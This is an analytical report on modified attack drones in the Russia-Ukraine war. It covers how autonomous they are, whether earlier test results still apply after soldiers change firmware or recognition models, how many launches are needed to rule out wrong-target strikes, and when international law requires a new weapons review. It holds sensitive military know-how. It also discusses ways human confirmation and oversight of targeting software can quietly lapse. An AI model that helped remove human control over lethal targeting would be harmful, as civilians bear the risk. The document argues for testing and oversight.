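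Examining a recovered drone can show its equipment and, if the memory survives, its software, but not easily what happened on a particular flight. The same equipment could attack by itself or suggest targets for an operator to confirm. The agency also belongs to one side in the war and has reasons to emphasise the threat. Its physical evidence is still better than anything published about the 2024 test, but it supports claims about what the V2U can do more strongly than claims about what it has done.

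Stepanenko describes Russian practice more cautiously. She told Euromaidan Press in early 2026 that a Russian operator still had to determine the target, after which the drone could increasingly pursue it alone. She said automatic decision-making was "still missing". She may have been describing Russian drones in general, and the V2U could be an exception. Otherwise, she and the intelligence agency disagree about what the V2U does.

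### How common autonomy is by late 2026

Euromaidan Press concluded from more than a dozen interviews with developers, manufacturers, soldiers and analysts that fully autonomous weapons "don't exist yet". But one interviewee, Walrus, said that both sides already had the capability but did not use it widely, and he expected use to grow over the following 18 months. Another, Jack, said that nobody had made independent search and attack reliable on a large scale. The two statements are compatible, since a weapon can exist without working well enough for regular use, but neither fits easily with the claim that such weapons do not exist. Kokhanovskyy's account and the analysis of the V2U contradict that claim directly.

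Part of the disagreement is over what counts as autonomous. Trench Art reports that autonomous drones are everywhere, but under the American definition, a drone that steers itself for the last few hundred metres towards a target its pilot chose is semi-autonomous. Most of the drones Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers describe in public fit that category, including the one NPR watched.

By late 2026, automatic steering after a target lock is common, and software that suggests targets to a pilot is in regular use. Both sides very probably have drones that search an area and attack without human approval, but public evidence suggests trials and limited use rather than standard practice. This assessment is less certain for Russia, which publishes little about its military AI.

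The military reasons to go further are strong. One operator could direct attacks on several targets at once, which would help a Ukrainian army short of soldiers. Crews could also launch from further back, an advantage when Russian units are hunting drone pilots. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, has said that Ukraine must win the race for autonomous weapons by 2027.

Some soldiers are reluctant to drop the confirmation step because a drone that mistakes a friendly vehicle for an enemy one may kill their own side. They have this selfish reason only where their own troops are nearby. Deep behind Russian lines there are few Ukrainian vehicles to hit by mistake, and there may be far more civilian traffic than at the front.

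Public estimates could also lag behind actual use. Small Wars Journal points out that a drone without a data link may leave no video or operator's log. If a unit changed its software so that its drones no longer waited for a pilot's approval, outsiders would probably not find out unless someone in the unit talked or the enemy recovered a drone with its memory intact.

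## What earlier tests prove about a modified weapon

A unit that modifies a drone still has some evidence about how it will perform. The manufacturer tested the drone before delivery, and the maker of an added guidance module usually has its own test results. If those results still apply to the modified drone, the unit can fly it at once. Otherwise the unit has to run new tests, which take days and drones it may not be able to spare.

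### The argument for reusing old results

Relying on old results assumes that the parts the manufacturer tested have not changed, that somebody tested the new part separately, and that the parts do not affect one another. Engineers routinely reason this way. For example, they do not repeat a car's crash tests when its owner fits a new radio.

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that justified confidence needs a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects the two. They write about AI agents that help commanders plan and direct operations, but the idea applies to any weapon. For a modified drone, the claim may still be that it hits the truck its pilot marked, and the evidence is still a series of hits on a test range. The modification weakens the argument connecting them, because the range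 flights may no longer resemble the flights the unit is about to make.

Units often cannot tell whether the tested parts have changed. For example, a unit that installed the PX4 update for smoother handling could easily have missed that it also changed the response to a lost data link.

An unchanged part can perform differently when its surroundings change. If Russian crews repaint their aircraft or lay tyres on them, recognition software trained on older pictures may miss them, even though its code is the same.

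Separate tests of the new part are also weaker evidence than they seem. A guidance module cannot fly by itself, so its maker must have tested it on some drone with some camera, and the hit rate is for that combination. ZIR's maker spends weeks fitting its module to each new type of drone, which would be unnecessary if the hit rate carried over. Richard and colleagues describe the same problem in AI agents. An agent in a larger system receives the output of other components instead of the inputs its testers chose. A module on a modified drone likewise receives whatever picture the unit's camera produces. If that camera has a wider view than the one in the maker's tests, a truck at the same distance covers fewer pixels, and the module may lose it sooner.

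Parts that each work as intended can still affect one another and cause an accident. In the US Navy's towing accident, the drone boat's distance-keeping software and the towline each did what they were meant to do. Richard and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which three AI programs separately plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each plan is sound on its own, but the plans assume different troop positions and timings. Testing the programs one by one would not reveal this conflict, because it appears only when the plans are combined.

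The argument that earlier test results still apply to a modified weapon holds in many ordinary cases, and it works best for one claim at a time. An engineer can often tell whether a particular change could affect a particular result, even though nobody can say in general whether a modified drone's old evidence is still good.

| Change | Old results that probably still hold | Results that need repeating |
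|---|---|---|
| Identical replacement motor | All, if the fitting is sound | A basic flight check |
| Radio frequency within the maker's range | Handling, target lock and recognition | Range and video quality |
| Larger battery | Recognition and radio links | Handling, flight range and hit rate with guidance |
| New firmware | Strength of the frame and motors | Handling, responses to faults and guidance |
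| New recognition model | Handling and radio links | Missed targets, false alarms and what the drone does with the labels |

The argument that an earlier test result still applies to a modified weapon is strong when there is a physical reason the change cannot affect that result. For example, a new recognition model does not weaken the frame, so earlier tests of the frame's strength still apply. The argument is weak when the only reason is that nobody has noticed a connection between the change and the result.

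### Eight assumptions behind a test result

Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found eight assumptions that testers commonly make about the system they are testing, all of which they argue are weaker for AI agents. Their paper excludes classical machine learning, which covers most recognition software on drones, so it applies to modified drones only by analogy. The examples in the last column suggest that the analogy is fairly close.

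| Assumption | What testers take for granted | How a field modification could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded behaviour | They can sort possible behaviour into classes and sample each one | A module lets the drone continue an attack without its pilot |
| Known inputs | They know what the system will receive | The unit fits a different camera |
| Fixed connections | They know what the system will exchange data with | The unit adds a second computer |
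| Repeatability | Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | Settings differ from one drone to the next |
| Current evidence | Results hold until someone declares a change | The unit updates software without recording it |
| Stable objective | The goal stays the same throughout | Software may switch to another truck |
| Composability | Tests of parts are a reliable guide to the whole | Firmware and module react differently to a lost link |
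| Supervision | An operator understands the system and can step in in time | Jamming cuts the link after the target lock |

A small one-way drone is easier to deal with than an AI agent because it remembers nothing from earlier flights, so two drones with the same hardware, software and settings should behave alike in the same conditions. An agent may keep memories from one task to the next, so it can behave differently next week even if its software version stays the same, and freezing its memory would make it much less useful. A unit that knows exactly what is on its drones has therefore solved a problem that developers of command systems still face. But many units probably don't know, because Ukraine's paperwork for altered drones mainly covers physical parts.

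### How many launches a claim needs

Even when a test result does carry over, it may prove less than it seems to. Ten hits in the first ten launches, the result reported for the TFL-1 module, sounds close to perfect. But if the true hit rate is p, the chance of ten hits in a row is p multiplied by itself ten times. The lowest rate that would produce such a run at least one time in 20 is:

p¹⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.74

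The test shows, at 95 percent confidence, only that the true hit rate is above about 74 percent. A module that misses one target in five on average would still have about an 11 percent chance of hitting every target in the test.

A pilot in the Nemesis brigade reported that about half of the brigade's first 20 strikes with the module succeeded. If the ten test launches and these strikes had the same underlying success rate, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in a hundred times. More likely, the conditions differed or success was counted differently. Either way, a brigade that had planned its missions around the test launches would have expected too high a success rate.

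Strikes on the wrong object are harder to rule out because they should be rare. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of launches end in one, a unit would need at least 299 launches without any. If the true rate were exactly 1 percent, the chance of that result would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5 percent.

| Rate of wrong-object strikes to rule out | Launches needed without a single one |
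|---|---|
| 10 percent or more | 29 |
| 5 percent or more | 59 |
| 1 percent or more | 299 |
| 0.1 percent or more | 2,995 |

A trial designed to allow for one wrong-object strike needs 473 launches to support the same 1 percent claim. The ten perfect launches rule out only wrong-object rates above about 26 percent.

These figures hold only if the launches are independent and resemble later use. Ten attacks on one parked car on a clear afternoon are closer to one test repeated ten times than to ten independent tests, because the light, background and target are the same. Richard and colleagues warn that when errors are related in this way, testers can underestimate their uncertainty.

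The number of launches required becomes much larger when a unit has many configurations. Five airframes, four firmware versions and three guidance modules can make 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 combinations. If results for one combination are no evidence about the others, testing them all to the 1 percent standard takes 60 × 299 = 17,940 launches. If wrong-object strikes depend only on the module, three series of tests, or 897 launches, are enough. Reusing old results would save about 17,000 launches in this example, so there is a strong reason to want the argument for reuse to be true.

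Testers can choose 20 of the 60 configurations so that every pair of parts appears at least once, which takes 5,980 launches. This approach assumes that no fault depends on a particular combination of three parts, so it could miss one that needs a specific airframe, firmware version and module together.

Spreading 299 launches across all 60 configurations reduces the testing needed, but gives each configuration only about five launches. A configuration that strikes the wrong object in 30 percent of its launches would still have about a one-in-six chance of passing all five. The average error rate for the whole fleet might be under 1 percent, which would greatly understate the danger to anyone near a drone with that configuration.

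According to OSW's *Game of drones*, Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces alone operate more than 250 drone models. Some would never carry a guidance module, but if each came in just one guided configuration, testing them all would take 74,750 launches. OSW estimates that a brigade uses several hundred FPV drones a month. At 500 a month, even the 17,940 launches in the smaller example would take a brigade three years.

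A crew can use the same drone for many test approaches by flying without explosives and breaking off before impact. At ten minutes each, 299 approaches would take about 50 hours of flying, which is realistic for a manufacturer or a national test centre but not for a workshop between missions. Breaking off early also leaves the last few metres untested.

### Combat as a test

Soldiers launch far more drones in combat than any manufacturer does in trials, so combat is a possible source of evidence about a modified weapon. It involves real jamming, targets that move and hide, and tired crews, which a test range can imitate only roughly. Feedback is also fast, because a pilot who has trouble with a modified drone in the morning can tell the workshop that afternoon. A brigade that launches 500 drones of one configuration a month would reach 299 launches in under three weeks.

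For some claims, field use is probably the best evidence available. If a new radio frequency works, pilots will know because they can still see and steer. If a firmware change makes drones crash on takeoff, the unit will find out on the first day.

Records of what guidance software does near a target are much worse. OSW cites an estimate that jamming neutralised up to 75 percent of all drones on both sides in 2024. A lost drone usually sends back no picture of where it went, and the explosion destroys any data it stored. Suppose a unit launches 100 guided drones, and its pilots see 45 hits and 15 misses but lose the picture on the other 40. The unit could report a success rate of 75 percent from the 60 flights it saw, but the true rate could be anywhere from 45 to 85 percent.

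The missing flights are also the ones that matter most, because a guidance module is most useful when jamming has cut the link and the pilot can't watch the flight. A second drone filming from above can fill some of the gaps, if the unit has one to spare and its camera is pointed the right way.

Other biases make the results look better than they are. Units have more reason to save and share a video of a burning tank than one of a drone that crashed in a hedge. The definition of success also varies. OSW reports that the accuracy of Ukrainian drones rose from 30 percent in 2022 to 70 percent two years later, but also that 60 to 80 percent of FPV strikes fail to destroy their targets. A drone can hit a tank without destroying it, so a unit could report either the hit rate or the destruction rate for the same drones.

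Harm to civilians is the hardest result to find out about. Few people can inspect a strike site behind enemy lines and report back to the unit that launched the drone. If the pilot mistook a civilian van for a military one, the unit will probably record the strike as a success, because the person checking the result relies on the same judgement that caused the mistake.

Enemy countermeasures also change while evidence accumulates. If a new decoy or jammer makes results out of date after a week, a brigade that launches 500 drones a month has only about 115 relevant launches to learn from. Even with perfect records and no wrong-object strikes in those launches, the brigade could conclude only that the rate of such strikes is below about 2.6 percent.

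Testing the weapon in combat also raises a moral objection. If the true rate of wrong-object strikes is 1 percent, a combat trial of 299 launches should produce about three. A strike that would damage an old car on a test range may kill someone in combat, and that death may be the only way the unit learns that its software has a fault.

Combat use can replace trials for faults that pilots notice quickly and whose main consequence is a lost drone, but it is a poor substitute for testing what the software attacks. Richard and colleagues argue that some evidence about AI agents can come only from use in the field, so the decision to use them must stay open to review. That seems right for drones too, but monitoring should come after a basic test, not replace one.

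### What the rules ask for after a change

Under the 2023 version of the Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons, testers must confirm that developers can quickly reprogram a weapon's AI on new data, partly so that they can correct unintended behaviour. After a weapon passes its initial operational tests, any further change must go through "appropriate" checks to make sure it has not degraded critical safety features. Testers must use automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible.

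The directive also distinguishes changes by their effect on the weapon's operating states. A guided drone might have one state in which the pilot is flying, another in which the software has locked onto a target, and a third in which the drone has abandoned the attack. If a change creates a new state, testers may have to examine how the drone behaves in it. The directive says that a change to how the drone moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system.

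This distinction is sensible because a tiny code change to how a weapon moves between states can have a large effect. For example, firmware that makes a locked-on drone continue its attack after losing the link adds no new state but removes one way for the attack to end.

The directive does not cover munitions that an operator guides by hand, so it seems to exclude ordinary FPV attack drones. It does cover semi-autonomous weapons, including those that steer automatically towards a target the operator chose. An American unit that adds target lock to a hand-flown attack drone would therefore probably bring it under these testing rules for the first time, and there might be no initial operational test to compare the result with.

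When there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the directive's requirement for senior approval of autonomous weapons, but not its section on testing. Commanders must also use these weapons consistently with their design and testing. On paper, then, a unit must still check what it changed, even if urgency shortens the approval process. In practice, a lot depends on how the word "appropriate" is interpreted, especially now that the Pentagon wants frontline troops to make modifications within 24 hours.

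Kapusta and colleagues propose a framework in which assurance lapses unless somebody maintains it. Before a system enters service, its developers write down how they will monitor it, collect feedback from operators, review incidents and manage different versions. They reassess the system at regular intervals and after major changes or newly discovered risks. A fault can send the system back to an earlier phase of testing.

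The regular reassessment is particularly useful for recognition software because it can catch a decline in performance caused by new camouflage rather than a new software version. But the framework works best when one organisation knows both the original evidence and the later changes, and in field modification the manufacturer has the evidence while the unit knows the changes. Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that the framework will need more detail for practical use.

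The framework also asks developers to document foreseeable misuse of a system. For a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, modification by users is highly foreseeable, so the manufacturer could test the most common changes before delivery.

### Checks a frontline unit could bear

A manufacturer could approve a range of changes in advance. It would test a drone with its lightest and heaviest permitted payloads, with several batteries, and at different speeds, then tell units which combinations they may use without further tests. The manufacturer would do this extra work only once for each model, and units would only have to stay within the limits.

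Testing the extremes of a range does not guarantee that every value between them is safe. RouthSearch found settings within ArduPilot's recommended ranges that stopped a simulated drone from landing. Pre-approved ranges also work better for weight and battery size than for target recognition. Developers of automated cars define the roads, weather and speeds in which a car may drive itself, and Richard and colleagues consider a similar approach for military AI. They point out that a battlefield is harder to describe in advance because the enemy tries to create untested conditions.

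*Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) recommends documented, standard interfaces between software modules, so that engineers can test and replace one module without access to the whole system. Changing that module would then require reassessing only the claims the change affects. In the earlier example, a unit would ideally rely on tests of 12 separate parts (five airframes, four firmware versions and three modules) instead of tests of 60 combinations.

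For this, a standard would have to specify how quickly the drone responds to a steering command and which component decides what happens when the link fails, as well as the connector. Otherwise two parts could exchange data correctly and still make the drone miss. Standard interfaces are a good long-term goal, but they will not help workshops now. Sofia and colleagues expect demonstrations of this step-by-step certification between 2027 and 2029, and tests of the full approach in realistic operations by 2030. They also say that methods from civilian industry still need testing against jamming and an active enemy.

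A regression test repeats earlier tests after a change to check whether anything that worked has stopped working. NASA recommends such tests after both software patches and hardware changes. A frontline unit could keep a short list of test flights and repeat them after every significant modification. How useful these flights are depends on how often a fault appears.

| How often the fault appears | Chance of seeing it in 5 flights | In 10 flights | In 30 flights |
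|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent of flights | 83% | 97% | Over 99% |
| 10 percent of flights | 41% | 65% | 96% |
| 1 percent of flights | 5% | 10% | 26% |

Ten flights are a good way to find a serious fault, but they are too few to rule out rare ones. Some faults, however, occur every time the conditions are the same. If new firmware makes a drone continue its attack after losing the link, one flight in which the link is cut can reveal the fault, while a hundred flights with a good link would not. A short list of tests should therefore concentrate on what the drone does when something goes wrong, since ordinary flights already show whether it handles well.

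Recognition software is easier to check because it doesn't need test flights. A unit or its supplier can run each new model on the same stored footage and compare its errors with the previous version's. The footage has to include plenty of civilian vehicles, and somebody has to keep adding new scenes, or the model may improve on the test while getting worse at the front. Even so, a nightly run on old footage would catch a model that had suddenly started labelling buses as trucks.

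The simplest remedy is to record the airframe, firmware, module, recognition model and payload of every armed drone. This may take a minute or two per drone, and less if the workshop prepares a batch together. A record does not make a drone safer by itself, but it lets the unit find other drones with the same fault. Commercial software companies increasingly keep a list of the components in each product, known as a software bill of materials. Sofia and colleagues note that European law is making such lists mandatory for civilian products, but that a secure military version is still an unsolved problem. An enemy who obtained the records could learn which drones have a known weakness.

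Records also make small tests more useful, because units can combine their results. If 20 brigades each recorded 15 launches of the same configuration, they would have 300 launches in total, just enough to support the 1 percent claim if none struck the wrong object. Without records, nobody would know whether those 300 drones had the same configuration. Of all the remedies, keeping records probably gives a frontline unit the most information for the least work.

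Sharing results works only if enough drones are the same, which supports the technician Manuti's request for fewer models. Units could still make urgent changes, but each new combination would start with less evidence than the common ones have.

### Delay against risk

Testing can delay weapons, and a unit left waiting for drones may lose soldiers who would otherwise have lived. People far from the front can easily underestimate this harm. In December 2024 Ukraine tried to bring order to its many drone models by requiring suppliers to obtain certificates of technical compliance and expert approval for military use. OSW says the rules lengthened procurement, created opportunities for corruption and delayed urgently needed drones.

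Skipping every test can also reduce the number of targets a unit hits. Suppose a unit launches 20 drones a day and hits six targets. A modification should raise this to ten, but there is a one-in-five chance that it contains a fault that cuts the number to two, and the unit would need a week to notice. A one-day test that finds the fault delays the expected improvement, losing an average of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 hits, but it avoids an average loss of 0.2 × 4 × 7 = 5.6 hits. The test is worth doing even if the unit cares only about hitting targets. A month-long test would lose 96 hits on the same assumptions and would clearly not be worth doing.

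But if the enemy has jammed the unit's frequency and its old drones are hitting nothing, even the faulty version is an improvement, and a day of testing does more harm than good. The special operations commander Andrii Khoma described this situation when he defended workshops near the front. If the modification only changes the frequency of a drone that a pilot steers all the way to the target, it makes sense to fly it before testing and keep records.

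The same reasoning does not justify untested changes to what a drone attacks. The example includes only hits and misses, not strikes on the wrong object, and the people most at risk from those strikes do not benefit from a faster modification. The amount of testing should therefore depend on what the change could do. New guidance or firmware should get at least a short regression test that includes a lost link. New recognition software should first pass a test on stored footage, and a pilot should confirm its targets until there is much better evidence about its false alarms.

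If a unit has no time even for that, it can restrict the drone's use instead of delaying it. It could fly an untested combination only where it has good reason to believe there are no civilians, or leave the new function switched off elsewhere. Richard and colleagues suggest that when testers cannot produce enough evidence, someone should take responsibility for the remaining uncertainty, and permission should expire when defined conditions are met. For a modified drone, a commander might allow one configuration on one stretch of the front for a week. The permission would end early if the enemy changed its decoys or the workshop changed the software again.

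## When a modification needs a new legal review

Although a commander can decide where an untested drone may fly, the state must determine through a legal review whether the weapon is lawful at all. Once soldiers alter a drone, it may no longer be the weapon the state's lawyers reviewed.

### The duty and whom it binds

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare "in some or all circumstances". This duty applies when the state studies, develops, acquires or adopts one. Means of warfare include equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. A method of warfare is a general way of using weapons, such as high-altitude bombing.

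More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, including Russia and Ukraine. The United States is not, and it denies that customary law requires such reviews, although its policy has required them since 1974. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, argues that even states outside the Protocol must review a weapon before fielding it, because the Geneva Conventions oblige them to ensure respect for the laws of war. However, Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons.

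According to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, by the US Army officers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, American reviewers ask whether a weapon's design causes unnecessary suffering, whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate (meaning that users cannot direct it at a particular military target), and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. Under Article 36, reviewers must also consider any other international law that binds the state, including human rights and environmental law. They assess the weapon's normal or expected use and do not have to foresee every misuse.

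A reviewer can approve a weapon with conditions. Buchan imagines an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well otherwise. The reviewer could give commanders a checklist based on those limits. A field modification can make such a condition useless. For example, if a reviewer approved a drone because its pilot could break off an attack, and new firmware removes that ability, the approval depends on a safeguard that no longer exists.

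In an ordinary purchase, a defence ministry can refuse to sign the contract until its lawyers have finished their review. A workshop that installs new firmware signs no contract and goes through no approval stage, so there is no obvious point at which to request a legal review. In Ukraine, the only record a unit must make when it reconfigures a drone is an accounting form.

The state's duty to conduct a legal review still applies when soldiers do the work in a workshop, because they act for the state. When a brigade buys guidance modules from its own budget, the state is arguably acquiring a means of warfare. Buchan adds that a state may not rely on the seller's view of whether a product is lawful, or on another state's review.

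### Alcala's test and the grenades

Reviewing every change would be impractical, so lawyers need a threshold. Ronald Alcala, a US Army officer who teaches at West Point, proposed one in the Lieber Institute's *Field-Modified Weapons under the Law of War* (2023). Under his test, a modified weapon needs a new national review if the change alters its mission, purpose or performance so much that it is no longer the weapon the state reviewed.

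A change that makes a firearm more durable would not need a new review. In Alcala's view, a modest increase in a howitzer's range would not need one either. An artillery round modified to scatter smaller munitions would need a new review, because it would affect a wide area instead of a single point.

Alcala's main case is the Ukrainian practice of dropping altered hand grenades from commercial drones, which raises separate legal questions about the drone, the grenade and the combination. A camera drone is not designed as a weapon, so Ukraine did not need to review it when buying it. Once soldiers have modified the drone to carry grenades, it is arguably part of a weapon system. Some scholars disagree, and by their reasoning a standard truck fitted with a rocket launcher is not a weapon system because nobody designed the truck for attacks.

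An altered grenade needs a new legal review only if the alterations change its mission, purpose or performance enough. Even if they do not, dropping it from a drone may be a new method of warfare, which would need its own review. The reviewer would mainly examine whether crews can aim the grenade at a specific military target and limit its effects.

Alcala does not say whether this method would pass a legal review. It very likely would, because a crew watching through the camera of a drone hovering over a trench can probably aim at least as well as a soldier throwing the same grenade over a wall. The case illustrates how a change can be large enough to need a review and still be lawful.

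### Applying the test to software

Alcala's examples are all physical changes. The test gives a clear result for only some of the software changes that Ukrainian units make or could make.

| Change | New national review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware that adds a radio frequency | No | The pilot still steers to the target |
| Firmware that continues an attack after the link fails | Probably | The pilot can no longer stop the attack |
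| Terminal guidance on a hand-flown drone | Yes, unless an earlier review covers it | Software now steers the last part of the attack |
| Recognition model retrained on new camouflage | Depends on its errors | The mission is the same, but the drone may flag different objects |
| Recognition model that adds people as a class of target | Yes | The drone has a new mission |
| Removal of the pilot's confirmation | Yes | Software now selects the targets |

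A state could review a type of terminal guidance module once, for use on small attack drones against vehicles that a pilot has chosen, and that review could cover thousands of drones. A unit that moves the module to a similar drone might then need new flight tests but no new legal review, provided the drone still hits what the pilot marked.

The retrained model is the hardest case. Its mission and purpose stay the same, and the unit hopes it will perform better. But if its false-alarm rate rose from 0.2 to 2 percent, about half of the vehicles it flagged on the road in the earlier example would be civilian. A lawyer cannot learn this from a description such as "retrained on winter footage", so somebody has to run the new model on test footage before the lawyer can apply the legal test.

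Recognition software may need a review even if it only draws boxes on a pilot's screen. Buchan classes AI systems that help people find targets as means of warfare, even though a human makes the final decision. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so an American lawyer would first have to decide whether the software was an integral part of the drone.

Alcala also words the threshold differently, calling for a new review when alterations "raise doubt about a modified weapon's legality". The two versions can lead to different conclusions. A retrained model may have the same mission and roughly the same performance, yet a lawyer who has seen no test results could reasonably doubt that it still distinguishes civilian vehicles from military ones. The version based on doubt is better for recognition software because it requires whoever made the change to show that errors have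 not increased.

Buchan would require a new review only after a "material change" to a weapon. Modifying software that defends a state's own network so that it attacks an enemy's would be material, but making a drone smaller and lighter to save fuel would not. Britain's defence ministry set a lower threshold in 2016, promising further review after any change in a system's use or capability. Australia plans to extend its reviews of autonomous weapons to cover their whole life. Buchan rejects continuous review of AI weapons, arguing that only a material change makes a weapon new.

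Requiring a new review only for material changes is reasonable if changes are few and distinct, but it could fail for a model that a unit retrains every week. Suppose each new version wrongly flags 10 percent more civilian vehicles than the one before. No single update looks material, but after 24 weeks the rate has risen almost tenfold. The remedy is to compare each version with the last one lawyers reviewed, not with last week's.

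### The American rule and the tanks with tyres

US Army Regulation 27-53 requires roughly this comparison. If soldiers change a fielded weapon so that it is no longer the system or capability described in the original request for review, the earlier review "is no longer valid", and the army must obtain a new one. The threshold is close to Alcala's, but the main difference is that the old approval lapses, so a unit cannot keep using the weapon under that approval while lawyers consider the change.

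Under the regulation, how much retraining the original request covers also depends on its wording. The request covers very little if it describes a drone with one fixed recognition model, but could cover much more if it describes regular retraining with a maximum error rate and a required test.

American policy is also stricter about when soldiers need permission. The Pentagon's practice has been to forbid unauthorised modifications, so soldiers need permission before they alter a weapon, not just before they use it. Alcala points out that international law does not require this and that the requirement can discourage useful experiments. It also fits badly with Hegseth's call for 24-hour modifications.

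Two officers, McKee and Colclough, call the central review process "a single point of failure". They illustrate the problem with a scenario from a symposium in May 2025, in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and the sensors of autonomous weapons stop recognising them. Engineers can update the software, perhaps within hours, but the enemy will soon try something else. If every update needs a new review from the army's National Security Law Division at headquarters, the lawyers will probably still be working on the update for one disguise when the next appears.

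They offer three proposals:

- Lawyers in the units would carry out preliminary reviews, and final approval would move up the legal chain as the weapon matured. Lower levels would have more authority during combat operations.
- Headquarters would delegate some categories of review to theatre level, the command responsible for a whole region. It could review a base system once and let the theatre's lawyers review modifications.
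- A faster central board would set priorities and fast-track urgent cases, with AI tools helping to screen the requests.

The officers also want the army to define a substantial modification more strictly, but they do not say when retraining on new enemy tactics should count as one. This matters more than who signs the review. If the tyre update needs no new review, most of the delay disappears, but the lawyer loses the chance to ask whether the software now mistakes farm vehicles for tanks.

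Some evidence suggests that a central office can work quickly. W. Hays Parks, who reviewed weapons for the US Army from 1979 to 2003, knew of no backlog. In urgent cases involving a weapon already reviewed, his office answered verbally and followed up in writing within a day or two. But Parks was judging his own office, and small drones had not yet multiplied the number of requests. If 100 brigades each made one significant software change a month, a central board would receive 1,200 requests a year, or nearly five every working day. Many might concern the same change, so a shared register of past decisions could save more time than a faster board.

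### Can a unit's lawyer judge the weapon?

The strongest objection to local review is that the lawyer would lack the necessary evidence. Buchan accepts that even a battlefield commander may conduct an Article 36 review, normally with a legal adviser. But with AI weapons, the commander and adviser may not understand the technology, may be unable to reach the people who do, and may not know all the relevant law. Buchan thinks teams of experts away from the battlefield may sometimes be the only people who can judge a weapon accurately. Parks went further and argued from the negotiating history of Article 36 that review must take place at national level.

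The lawyer's independence is also a problem. A unit's lawyer works beside the commander who wants to fly the drone that night, and may find it hard to withhold approval when soldiers are dying for lack of working drones. A lawyer in the capital faces less of this pressure, but still some.

Headquarters may have no more evidence than the unit does. If nobody has tested a firmware update installed last night, a specialist in Washington or Kyiv has nothing to examine either, while the unit's lawyer can at least question the technician who installed it. Without a quick local review, there may also be no review at all. In an earlier Lieber Institute article, Michael Meier recommends moving reviews to lawyers closer to the front and having the central reviewers assist them, which would partly make up for the missing expertise. McKee and Colclough suggest sending the final decision up the legal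 chain, which would give the local lawyer some protection from the commander.

Alcala's proposal avoids much of the objection because the unit's lawyer would decide only whether a change needs a new national review, not whether the weapon is lawful. Article 82 of the Protocol already requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders when necessary. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of the law on cyber operations, provides a precedent. Most of its drafters thought that a legal adviser's advice could replace a formal review of a cyber capability.

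This division seems right for most field modifications. A lawyer without training in neural networks can ask whether a change affects what the drone attacks, who chooses the target, what happens when the link fails, or how far the explosion reaches. If the answer to all four is no, the unit can go ahead. If the technician does not know, the change needs more testing before anybody can review it. Changes to target recognition should go to a higher level with the test results, and the unit could leave the new function switched off until it receives an answer.

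A preliminary legal review would fail if technicians did not tell the lawyer about their changes, so it depends on version records that many units probably do not keep.

### What is known of Ukrainian practice

Very little is public about how Ukraine reviews modified weapons. Alcala quotes a report from the first year of the full-scale war that drone units shared modifications in chat groups and then used them "with little oversight". That report is old and concerns oversight in general, so lawyers may have seen some of the changes. Alcala's examples of states with formal review mechanisms include the United States, the Netherlands, Sweden and Australia, but not Ukraine or Russia.

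States often keep their reviews secret for security reasons, as Buchan notes, and Ukraine may conduct unpublished ones. The most sensible time for a review would be when the ministry certifies a product such as the TFL-1 guidance module. But that review would not cover changes a unit later makes to the software. Ukraine's decision to let commanders approve reconfigured drones without higher authorisation also removed one stage at which a national reviewer might have noticed those changes.

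### The UN talks

Article 36 does not mention modifications, so a new international text could settle when they need a review. A group of government experts (the GGE on LAWS) has been working on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The group's *Rolling text*, a draft dated 18 December 2025, says states should review modifications to existing lethal autonomous weapons if these have "a significant impact" on how the weapons identify, select and engage targets, or on their expected effects.

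This threshold suits software better than Alcala's does, because it is based on the functions that a new recognition model changes. A model that finds disguised tanks clearly affects target identification, even though the drone's mission is the same. But the provision covers only weapons that are already autonomous. Adding target lock to a hand-flown drone would normally fall outside it, since the pilot still selects the target. Removing the pilot's confirmation would create a new autonomous weapon, which the draft's separate provision on legal reviews should cover.

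Under the draft, states "should" conduct reviews in addition to meeting their legal obligations. In a statement to the group in March, the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) objected that Article 36 already makes weapons reviews an obligation. Softer wording in a new text could not cancel that duty for Russia and Ukraine, but it might lead states outside the Protocol to treat reviews as optional.

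According to United Nations transcripts of the group's last session, Peru's delegate attached particular importance to keeping the text on legal reviews, including for substantive modifications, and Mexico also argued that reviews were necessary. The transcripts also record Türkiye insisting that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, relays a Washington Post account that American and Russian diplomats had several safeguards deleted on the last day, including requirements that weapons work predictably and reliably and that people review targets identified by AI before a strike. The reported deletions do not include the review of modifications, though the list may be incomplete. Losing the reliability requirement still matters for modified drones,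 because a reviewer could have used it to demand test results.

The final report also changed the description of an autonomous weapon. Earlier drafts required the weapon and its technology to be "functionally integrated", but the adopted text requires only that they operate together. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari argues that the new wording could cover loose networks whose parts change from one mission to the next, and that even their sensors might then need an Article 36 review. On this reading, a unit could create an autonomous weapon just by linking a reconnaissance drone to an attack drone, without altering either one.

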